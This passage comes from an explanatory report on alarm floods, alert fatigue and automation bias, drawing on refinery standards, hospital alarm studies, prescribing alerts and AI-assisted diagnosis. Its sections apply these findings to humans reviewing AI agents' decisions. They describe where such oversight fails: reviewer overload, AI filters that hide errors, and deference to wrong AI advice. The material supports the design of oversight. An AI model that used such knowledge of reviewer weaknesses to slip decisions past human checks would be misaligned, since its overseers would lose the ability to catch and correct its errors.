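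Stanton and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute for a major incident at a nuclear power station. They also cite a 1983 study in which only 7% of alarms led the operator to act. HPOG reports 8,500 alarms in a single incident at the gas plant in Longford, Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998.

Engineers call this an alarm flood. The usual definition is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) takes this definition from the standards. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Each of the two operators at Milford Haven was getting alarms at almost 13 times the rate that starts a flood.

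### The numerical targets

Three documents set the targets. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. ISA-18.2 is the American standard, and IEC 62682 is the international one. Their main numbers are close to each other, and the IChemE Safety Centre combines them into one scale:

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
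|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes in steady running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms by priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | |

The limit is one alarm per ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading start to recover. Ideally, one alarm is over before the next begins, but an average rate can't guarantee this. If alarms arrive at random and average one per ten minutes, there is a 63% chance that the next alarm will come within ten minutes of the last.

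The average also doesn't show whether alarms arrive in floods. A console with 144 alarms a day meets the target of one per ten minutes even if all 144 arrive within the same hour. If alarms were independent of each other, a console that met the target would have more than ten in a ten-minute period about once in 1,900 years. Floods happen far more often than that because many alarms can have the same cause, so the standards limit the peak rate separately. The limit on time in flood is still fairly generous, since 1% of a week is about an hour and 40 minutes.

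### One alarm, one action

The standards also limit alarms to problems that require the operator to act. HSE adds that each alarm should have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out.

A message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm, because the operator doesn't need to act on it. The software can record it in a log. The current edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), therefore treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms.

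To apply the rule to an existing plant, a team reviews the alarms and writes down a reason for each. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* suggests questions such as what the person has to do, how long they have, and what happens if they miss the alarm. If nobody can name an action, the team removes the alarm or turns it into a log entry. Reviewing thousands of alarms takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that plants with few problems start with the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly.

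The rule reduces the number of alarms without requiring operators to work faster, and it may make them less likely to ignore the alarms that remain. The drawback is that the team may be wrong about which alarms matter. Floods can also still happen, because 30 alarms that each require action can arrive together.

### What the numbers rest on

Committees set the targets before anyone had tested them much. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the numbers come largely from the practical experience of the companies that helped write the standards. That experience has some value, but companies that have to meet a limit also have an interest in where it is set.

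The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, later commissioned experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated pipeline. They received 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes, listed by time or grouped by priority. Response times did not differ between 1 and 10 alarms, but performance dropped severely between 10 and 20. Grouping the alarms by priority made people faster.

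The volunteers in the first experiment were students, each run lasted only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms had high priority, far more than the standards recommend. The second experiment in Buddaraju's *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) therefore used 25 working pipeline and refinery operators, hour-long runs with 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes, and the recommended mix of priorities. Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Grouping alarms by priority no longer made a significant difference, perhaps because so few had high priority.

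David Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who worked on the research, report in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* that the professionals took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, 180 arrive in an hour, and an operator who needs 26 seconds for each has time for about 138. The professionals kept up with the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones, which piled up.

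When the professionals repeated part of the students' test, they were no faster than the students at 10 alarms per 10 minutes but about twice as fast at 20. A trial with few alarms could therefore make a novice look as good as an expert.

Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the official targets are conservative. This seems right for simply handling alarms, since the professionals coped with more than twice the flood threshold. But they had no other work to do during the test, and the researchers warn that an alarm rate means little without knowing what else the operator is doing. *Chemical Engineering*'s *Facts at your Fingertips* on alarm management is more cautious and suggests that operators might manage ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

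The experiments also measured how quickly and accurately people responded to alarms. The operators at Milford Haven needed to work out that many alarms had one cause, and a person can answer each alarm promptly without recognizing this. An alarm rate limit based on response times may therefore be too high for operators to diagnose the underlying problem.

### How well plants meet the targets

The best survey, *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, dates from 2005 and covered 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, the consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third had fewer than one and about another quarter had one to two, so the target is achievable, but roughly four in ten were above even the "manageable" level.

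Chemical Processing cites an HSE study in which 95% of consoles had average monthly peaks of 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes, at least three times the flood threshold.

Recent public figures seem to be scarce. *Chemical Engineering* says thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry. If one operator received 2,000 a day, that would be about 14 every ten minutes, a constant flood, but the magazine doesn't specify how many operators share the load. In a 2016 bachelor's dissertation on two companies, Guy Hills found that high-priority alarms were five to six times as common as the standards allow, which means they made up about a quarter of all alarms or more. Two companies can't represent an industry, but HSE found the same fault at Milford Haven. People who assign priorities have a reason to choose "high", since nobody wants to have given a low priority to an alarm that preceded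 an explosion.

### A limit on demand in AI review

The method behind these standards could also work for people who review an AI's decisions. Engineers estimate how long an operator needs for one alarm, set a limit per person before the plant starts up, and then count the alarms once it is running. If there are too many, they fix the alarms or add staff. Before deploying an AI system, a company could set a limit on decisions per reviewer, with a separate limit for the busiest ten minutes, and could keep a log to check whether reviewers exceed the limits.

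The rule that each alarm should call for an action could also apply to the review of AI decisions. If a reviewer can't act on a notice, the software can log it instead of showing it. Filtering is riskier here than in a refinery, though, because someone has to decide which of the AI's outputs need attention. If software decides, the reviewer won't see the errors it misses.

The numerical limits on alarm rates don't carry over to the review of AI decisions. Refinery engineers know which variables matter, such as levels, pressures and flows, so they can set a limit for each and write down the correct response in advance. When an AI agent proposes to delete a folder, no instrument can measure whether the billing staff still need its contents, and the right answer may differ from one folder to the next. Requests for approval also appear whether or not anything is wrong, so the reviewer has to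 detect problems, a job that sensors do in a plant. Reviewers may also never find out that they wrongly approved a decision, whereas an operator who opens the right valve sees the level fall.

HSE assumes that people fail fairly often, even with the advantages of a plant. For a well-designed system, HSE's *Control systems* gives a typical figure of one failure in ten for an operator who has to take the correct action on demand. One in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These figures are equivalent to reviewer hit rates of 90% and 99%, but they apply to people who have an alarm to alert them and a written response to follow. A company whose reviewers have neither would need evidence before claiming similar hit rates.

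The company could get that evidence by adapting the Louisiana experiments. Reviewers would work through batches containing planted errors at several speeds, for at least an hour at a time, alongside their usual duties. The company would record the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each speed, then set its limit below the speed at which reviewers begin to miss more errors.

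## Hospital alarms and prescribing alerts

The operators at Milford Haven were flooded with warnings for a few hours, but hospital staff get warnings all day, most of which need no action. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to warnings after many false or useless ones. Hospitals usually call this alarm fatigue when the warnings are sounds from patient monitors.

A patient's death at a well-known American hospital brought the problem to public attention in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

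### Two and a half million alarms in a month

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

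Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems that the hospital considered serious enough to need an audible alarm. They compared the heart's electrical signal, recorded from seven angles, with the patient's blood pressure and oxygen readings. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the pressure in the artery was still pulsing. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false.

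One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal from most angles, produced 45% of the alarms checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm.

Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and guidelines recommend treating it only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for this rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the alarms were for episodes that lasted that long. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who ignored all these alarms would nearly always have been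 right, but would have missed the few emergencies.

Some false alarms came from everyday movement. Toothbrushing can look like a dangerous rhythm from six of the seven angles, and the bedside screen showed only two of those angles. Other alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a permanently irregular heartbeat of about 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. The monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have prevented many of them by raising the limit and silencing the alert for the known irregular rhythm.

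The study counted alarms but didn't measure nurses' responses, so it shows why staff might stop responding but not that they did. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on exactly how it grows with the number of alarms. Of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors covered in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and ignored alarms, and 14 found positive ones.

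### Why doctors accept fewer alerts

Prescribing software gives researchers a better record of responses. An alert appears when a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. The doctor either accepts the alert, for example by cancelling the order, or overrides it and continues. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

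In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Under the first, overload, clinicians get too much information to pick out what matters, especially when much of it is useless. Under the second, desensitization, they respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it many times. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York. A clinician typically received over 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about a fifth of them.

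For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, the share they accepted was 30% lower in relative terms. If clinicians with three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, for example, those with four would accept about 14% and those with five about 10%. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

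This pattern fits overload from uninformative alerts better than general tiredness from a busy job. It also suggests that clinicians learn which warnings are worth reading. When they overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they first accepted it.

The study did not find desensitization. Of the six new reminders that the researchers could follow over time, only the one for flu vaccination had acceptance that peaked early and then fell, and patients who came later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

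The 30% figure compares clinicians with each other, so it doesn't mean that adding a fourth reminder to a particular visit would cause a 30% fall. Clinicians who get many reminders may have sicker patients, with more urgent things to discuss than a vaccination. The researchers allowed for differences in patients' illnesses, but they had no data on time pressure or interruptions. They also didn't check whether repeated reminders were useless.

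### An override can be careless or correct

A high override rate may mean that doctors click alerts away without reading them, or that they read the alerts, find that most are wrong and rightly continue.

Suppose 5% of alerts are true, meaning the doctor should change the order. That rate is realistic for some systems. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, about one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

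Out of 1,000 alerts, then, 50 are true and 950 are false. A careful doctor reads every alert, accepts 80% of the true ones and wrongly accepts 2% of the false ones. A careless doctor accepts the same number of alerts but picks them without reading:

| | Careful doctor | Careless doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts accepted | 59 | 59 |
| Override rate | 94% | 94% |
| True alerts accepted, of 50 | 40 | 3 |
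| True alerts overridden | 10 | 47 |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 99% | 95% |

Researchers can't distinguish the two by the override rate. The share of correct overrides barely helps, because nearly all alerts are false and so nearly any override is correct. A useful comparison is how many true alerts each doctor accepts, which requires examining accepted alerts as well as overridden ones.

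Checking alerts can still be worthwhile when only 5% of them are true. If each check takes 30 seconds, a doctor spends ten minutes on average for each true alert. That is a good use of time if the alert prevents a serious bleed, but perhaps not if it prevents mild nausea. However, doctors learn from experience, and a rate this low is discouraging. A doctor who gets 20 alerts has a 36% chance of seeing no true ones.

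Doctors may also dismiss a correct alert because it came at the wrong moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interviewee described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and getting an alert about something else, though that alert might have been useful an hour later.

### How studies judge an override

Researchers usually tell good overrides from bad ones by having a pharmacist or doctor read the patients' charts for a sample of overrides. In the usual procedure, as Poly and colleagues describe it, the team writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier studies. The reviewer then checks whether the reason for the override fits the criteria and the chart. For example, overriding a drug interaction alert may be acceptable if the patient has already taken the two drugs together without trouble, or if the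 doctor will monitor the patient. Often a second reviewer judges some of the same cases, and the two discuss any disagreements.

Reviewers within a study agreed well, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This doesn't show that their criteria were strict enough, because two people who apply the same lenient criteria should also agree. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overrides, and one team of reviewers might accept that statement while another looks for the blood test.

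Across studies, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug interactions, one study of intensive care in 2016 put it at 82% and another at 0%. The hospitals may have had very different alerts, but a gap this large suggests that the studies also used different standards to judge whether an override was appropriate. Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether patients were harmed, and those five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

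*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* shows that carelessness, or at least poor judgement, can be a large part of the problem. It covers primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Prescribers there accepted 40% of the alerts that remained. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The other third exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the average prescriber may have done better. Even so, prescribers in a system with better alerts can't assume that overrides are almost always safe.

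### Does each decision make the next one worse?

Doctors might also override alerts because they have already made too many decisions that day. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, define decision fatigue as a gradual shift, after a long period of making decisions, toward choices that take less mental effort.

Several studies of prescribing seem to show decision fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes two of them. In a study by Linder and colleagues, primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shift went on. Philpot and colleagues found that primary care doctors prescribed more opioids for low back pain by the end of the day. Writing the prescription is the easy option, because a doctor who refuses has to explain why.

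The idea comes from the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and choice draw on a limited supply of mental energy. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and then both do a second demanding task. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task. Many small studies found that it did, but most large replications did not. In 2016, a project led by Martin Hagger ran the same experiment on over 2,000 people in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero. In 2021, a project in 36 laboratories led by Kathleen Vohs, who had earlier published evidence for the theory, found at most a very small effect.

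A laboratory task lasts minutes, so these failures don't rule out a decline over a full day of medical work. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline in 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent, to be on the safe side, and to choose their own most common rating more often. A journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data, so they could not adjust the analysis to fit the results.

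Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. This comparison alone would have supported decision fatigue, but different patients may call in the evening, for instance because ordinary clinics have closed. The earlier prescribing studies could have the same weakness. Doctors in a clinic that is running late also have less time per patient, which could lead them to prescribe more antibiotics even if they aren't mentally depleted.

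Andersson and colleagues therefore compared nurses who took calls at the same time in the afternoon. Some had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while others had just started. Calls went to whichever nurse was free, so both groups got similar patients. The nurses who had worked longer gave ratings that were 0.05 standard deviations higher, a tiny difference that could be due to chance, and they were not clearly more likely to choose their usual rating. Ratings before and after breaks did not support decision fatigue either. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect. An exploratory analysis of 203,100 earlier ratings had given similar results.

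The study measured the pattern of ratings, not their accuracy, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. The nurses also had software that guided them through the symptoms, which may have protected them from the effects of tiredness. The study covered one service in one country.

People get tired, and the vigilance experiments show that they lapse more often during a long watch. Prescribing also changes over the day in some clinics, whatever the cause. But the claim that each decision uses up a reserve, so that a few hours of ordinary decisions make the next ones noticeably worse, has lost most of its support. Better reasons to limit reviewers' hours include lapses of attention and lack of time per case.

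### Showing fewer alerts

One remedy is to sort alerts into tiers by severity and interrupt the doctor only for the serious ones. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) studied how this affects responses to interaction alerts in hospitals. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software had tiers and 34% where it did not.

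The difference is large, but it comes from comparing hospitals that could differ in other ways. A hospital would also record a rate of exactly 100% if its software refused the order. Blocking an order can be the right design for a deadly drug combination, but it wouldn't show that doctors had become more attentive.

Hospitals can also remove the less important alerts altogether. In January 2014 a medical center in Baltimore stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. For orders with only one alert, where the researchers could tell what the doctor was responding to, acceptance changed as follows:

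| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

If useless alerts had been wearing doctors down, removing them should have made doctors pay more attention to the other types, but it did not. Even the improvement for interaction alerts may not reflect a change in behaviour. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones, the overall acceptance rate before the change would have been 2.1%, and removing the intermediate alerts would have raised it to 3.9% by itself. The researchers could not check this because the earlier records did not separate the two levels.

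Doctors also cancelled fewer orders after an interaction alert, down from 398 to 175. Some of the difference may be errors that the old alerts would have caught. The study did not measure harm to patients, so it can't show whether the quieter system was safer.

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units gives better evidence, because it measured the drugs patients received. The units switched in random order to software that warned only about drug interactions that matter in intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that patients then received 12 to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may come from introducing the new alerts rather than from removing irrelevant ones.

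A hospital can set a monitor to delay its alarm in case the problem goes away. Drew and colleagues recorded 6,196 alarms for a change in one part of the heart signal that can indicate poor blood supply. The change counts as a sign of this only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91% of the alarms ended sooner, so a one-minute delay would have prevented them. This estimate was calculated from recorded alarms, and the delay itself was not tested. A delay is also suitable only for warnings that can wait, and would be dangerous if the patient's heart had stopped.

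### AI filters and the alerts nobody sees

Hospitals have begun to use AI to decide which alerts staff see. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* covers 445 patients with small heart monitors under the skin, which send recordings for staff to check. After the hospitals switched on an AI filter, the number of alerts that staff reviewed fell 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter suppressed 1,007 alerts, and the rest of the fall, about 750, happened because the monitors sent fewer alerts. The reduction measures how much less staff had to read, but someone would have to read the 1,007 suppressed recordings to learn how many contained a real problem.

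A filter can raise the share of alerts that are relevant and still hide most of the useful ones. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that a commercial AI system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel gave almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. Suppose the older rules gave 10,000 alerts and 5% of them, or 500, were relevant. If "five times more relevant" means 25%, the new system would give about 100 alerts and only 25 relevant ones, compared with 500 before.

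Many of the old warnings may have been repeats, so the hospital didn't necessarily lose 475 useful ones. The new system may also catch different errors. In a study at two medical centers in Boston, the existing software would have missed 68.2% of what the same AI product flagged. But a hospital that wants to replace its old alerts also needs to know what the new system misses.

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a direct test of whether the software misses prescriptions that need a change. Two pharmacists read every prescription on selected days, whether or not the software had flagged it, and found none it had missed. Because reading every prescription takes so much work, each test lasted only one to five days and included few prescriptions that needed a change. If there were 30 such prescriptions and the software caught them all,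 its true miss rate could still be almost 10%.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that filters trained on clinicians' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. If hurried doctors habitually dismiss a warning about a dangerous combination, a filter trained on their overrides will learn to suppress it, and even a careful doctor won't see it. Training the filter on pharmacists' chart reviews would avoid copying those habits, but each review takes far longer than recording an override.

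## Doctors reading scans and heart sounds with AI advice

A hospital can combine a doctor with a diagnostic AI in two ways. The AI can suggest a diagnosis for every patient for the doctor to check, or it can sort patients by risk so that doctors spend more time on the ones it picks out, much as an alert filter selects which heart recordings staff will see. In experiments on checking, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced doctors, while a large Swedish trial of sorting had good results. These results are hard to compare because the checking experiments included far more AI errors than doctors would normally see in a clinic.

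### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale called BI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

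| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong category for 12 mammograms, very experienced radiologists still rated five or six of them correctly on average, while inexperienced radiologists rated only two or three correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow the AI when it suggested a higher category than the correct one.

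The radiologists also gave a wrong rating to almost one in five mammograms when the suggestion was right. Someone who accepted every suggestion in the set of 40 would have scored 70%. At the rates in the table, very experienced radiologists would score about 71% on that set, making them the only group to do better than the fake AI alone. Inexperienced radiologists would score about 62%.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done without one. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. It isn't clear which way these differences bias the result, because radiologists might be more careful with real patients but less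 suspicious of an AI that is hardly ever wrong.

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004, before current AI, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule 33% to 48% of incorrect computer advice on mammograms.

Experience gave better protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 scans with and without AI. For scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. They may have been able to recognize that the marked spot was harmless.

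### When the AI misses the cancer

A false mark at least gives the doctor a place to look. If the AI misses a cancer, the doctor has to find it with no mark to guide them, on an image that the AI has in effect labelled normal.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with a commercial product and ten readers from the British NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's hit rate fell from 71% to 39%. (Doctors call this rate sensitivity, but it is the hit rate H and not d′.)

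The AI also marked 14 cases without cancer, but readers using it recalled fewer of these women for further tests. The share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the AI placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores beside the marks may have reassured them.

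In both groups of cases, readers became less willing to call a mammogram suspicious. A stricter criterion explains this at least as well as a loss of skill does. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so some of the change could also come from having seen the cases before. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60.

Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on a point slightly less often when the AI had missed the cancer, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. This difference is too small to explain the whole drop in the hit rate. Readers may have looked at the right place and dismissed what they saw, which would be a failure of judgement rather than attention.

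AI marks can improve reading too. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The Radiological Society of North America reports that 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. It also reports no evidence of a change in average reading time, hit rate or false-alarm rate taken separately. Looking less at the rest of the breast saves effort when the AI has marked the cancer, but risks missing a cancer that the AI did not mark.

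### Written diagnoses are harder to check

Doctors now also get written diagnostic advice from language models. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a model when they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, so the course didn't fully protect them from bad advice. Because the trial had no untrained group, it's unknown whether the course helped.

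Another trial in the review suggests that doctors can fail to use good advice. Fifty physicians diagnosed difficult cases, either with ordinary reference material alone or with GPT-4 as well. Their median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A more accurate model than GPT-4, which is now old, would not by itself solve the problem, because these physicians already had access to better answers than their own.

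In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, by contrast, software that marked possible polyps during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez suggests that the results differ because a mark on a video is easier to check than a written diagnosis. A doctor can check a mark by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much of the reasoning that the diagnosis was supposed to save. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for both results.

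Physicians also defer to human experts. In one experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. The Greek teachers, by contrast, sometimes deferred more to an AI.

### An AI that got worse while doctors used it

An AI that works well when a hospital introduces it may later become less reliable, for example because a new microphone produces recordings unlike its training data. Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in four stages of ten recordings each.

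| Stage | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81%, below the AI |
| 2 | 60% | Above the AI, below people working alone |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI, below people working alone |
| 4 | 0% | 58%, still below people working alone |

The participants caught some of the AI's errors, since they outperformed it in the last three stages, but they would have done better without its advice. They had only two answers to choose from, so every mistake they made in the last stage meant they had ended up agreeing with the AI.

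Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said it had. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong.

In the last stage, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different heart recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. Because the AI's wrong answers and the confusing pictures came at the same time, the study can't show how much each contributed to the final drop. Real malfunctions may also be slower and more uneven. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the drop, because half the participants gave a judgement before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of these unaided judgements did not decline significantly.

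Doctors can also fail to notice that a system has performed poorly from the start. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily calculate either figure.

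### Judging first

The participants who gave unaided judgements were part of a test of cognitive forcing, a remedy that makes reviewers reason before they accept advice. It can require them to record their own answer first, make them wait for the advice, or show the advice only on request. It is meant to lead a doctor who has already listened for a murmur to treat the AI's answer as a second opinion.

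*To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known evidence for cognitive forcing. In its online experiment, people made decisions about the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice with an explanation. But people disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for people who generally enjoy thinking hard. A reviewer with a long queue might therefore try to get round such a design, for instance by entering any answer to see the AI's.

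Judging first did not help with the heart sounds. In the last stage, the group that judged first was 52% accurate, about the same as tossing a coin, and the group that saw the AI's answer first was 65% accurate. Each group had 24 people and accuracy varied widely within them, so a gap of this size in one stage could be due to chance. Across all four stages, neither group was reliably better. The study is evidence that judging first didn't help on this task, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

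Part of the reason may be that judging first gives doctors an answer of their own but no grounds for preferring it. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of heart sounds and believes that the AI is right about 96%. When they disagree about whether a sound is normal, exactly one of them is right. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 0.89

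So a doctor who believes the 96% accuracy figure should usually defer to the AI, however carefully they listened. If the AI is right only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.25, and the doctor should keep their own judgment. On this view, the doctors went wrong in the later stages because they kept using an outdated figure for the AI's accuracy.

The participants' ratings fit this account. In the group that judged first, confidence in their own initial answers fell faster than trust in the AI, although those answers had not become less accurate. The trial gave them no feedback about who was right, so they could not tell whether a disagreement was their mistake or the AI's, and many seem to have assumed it was their own.

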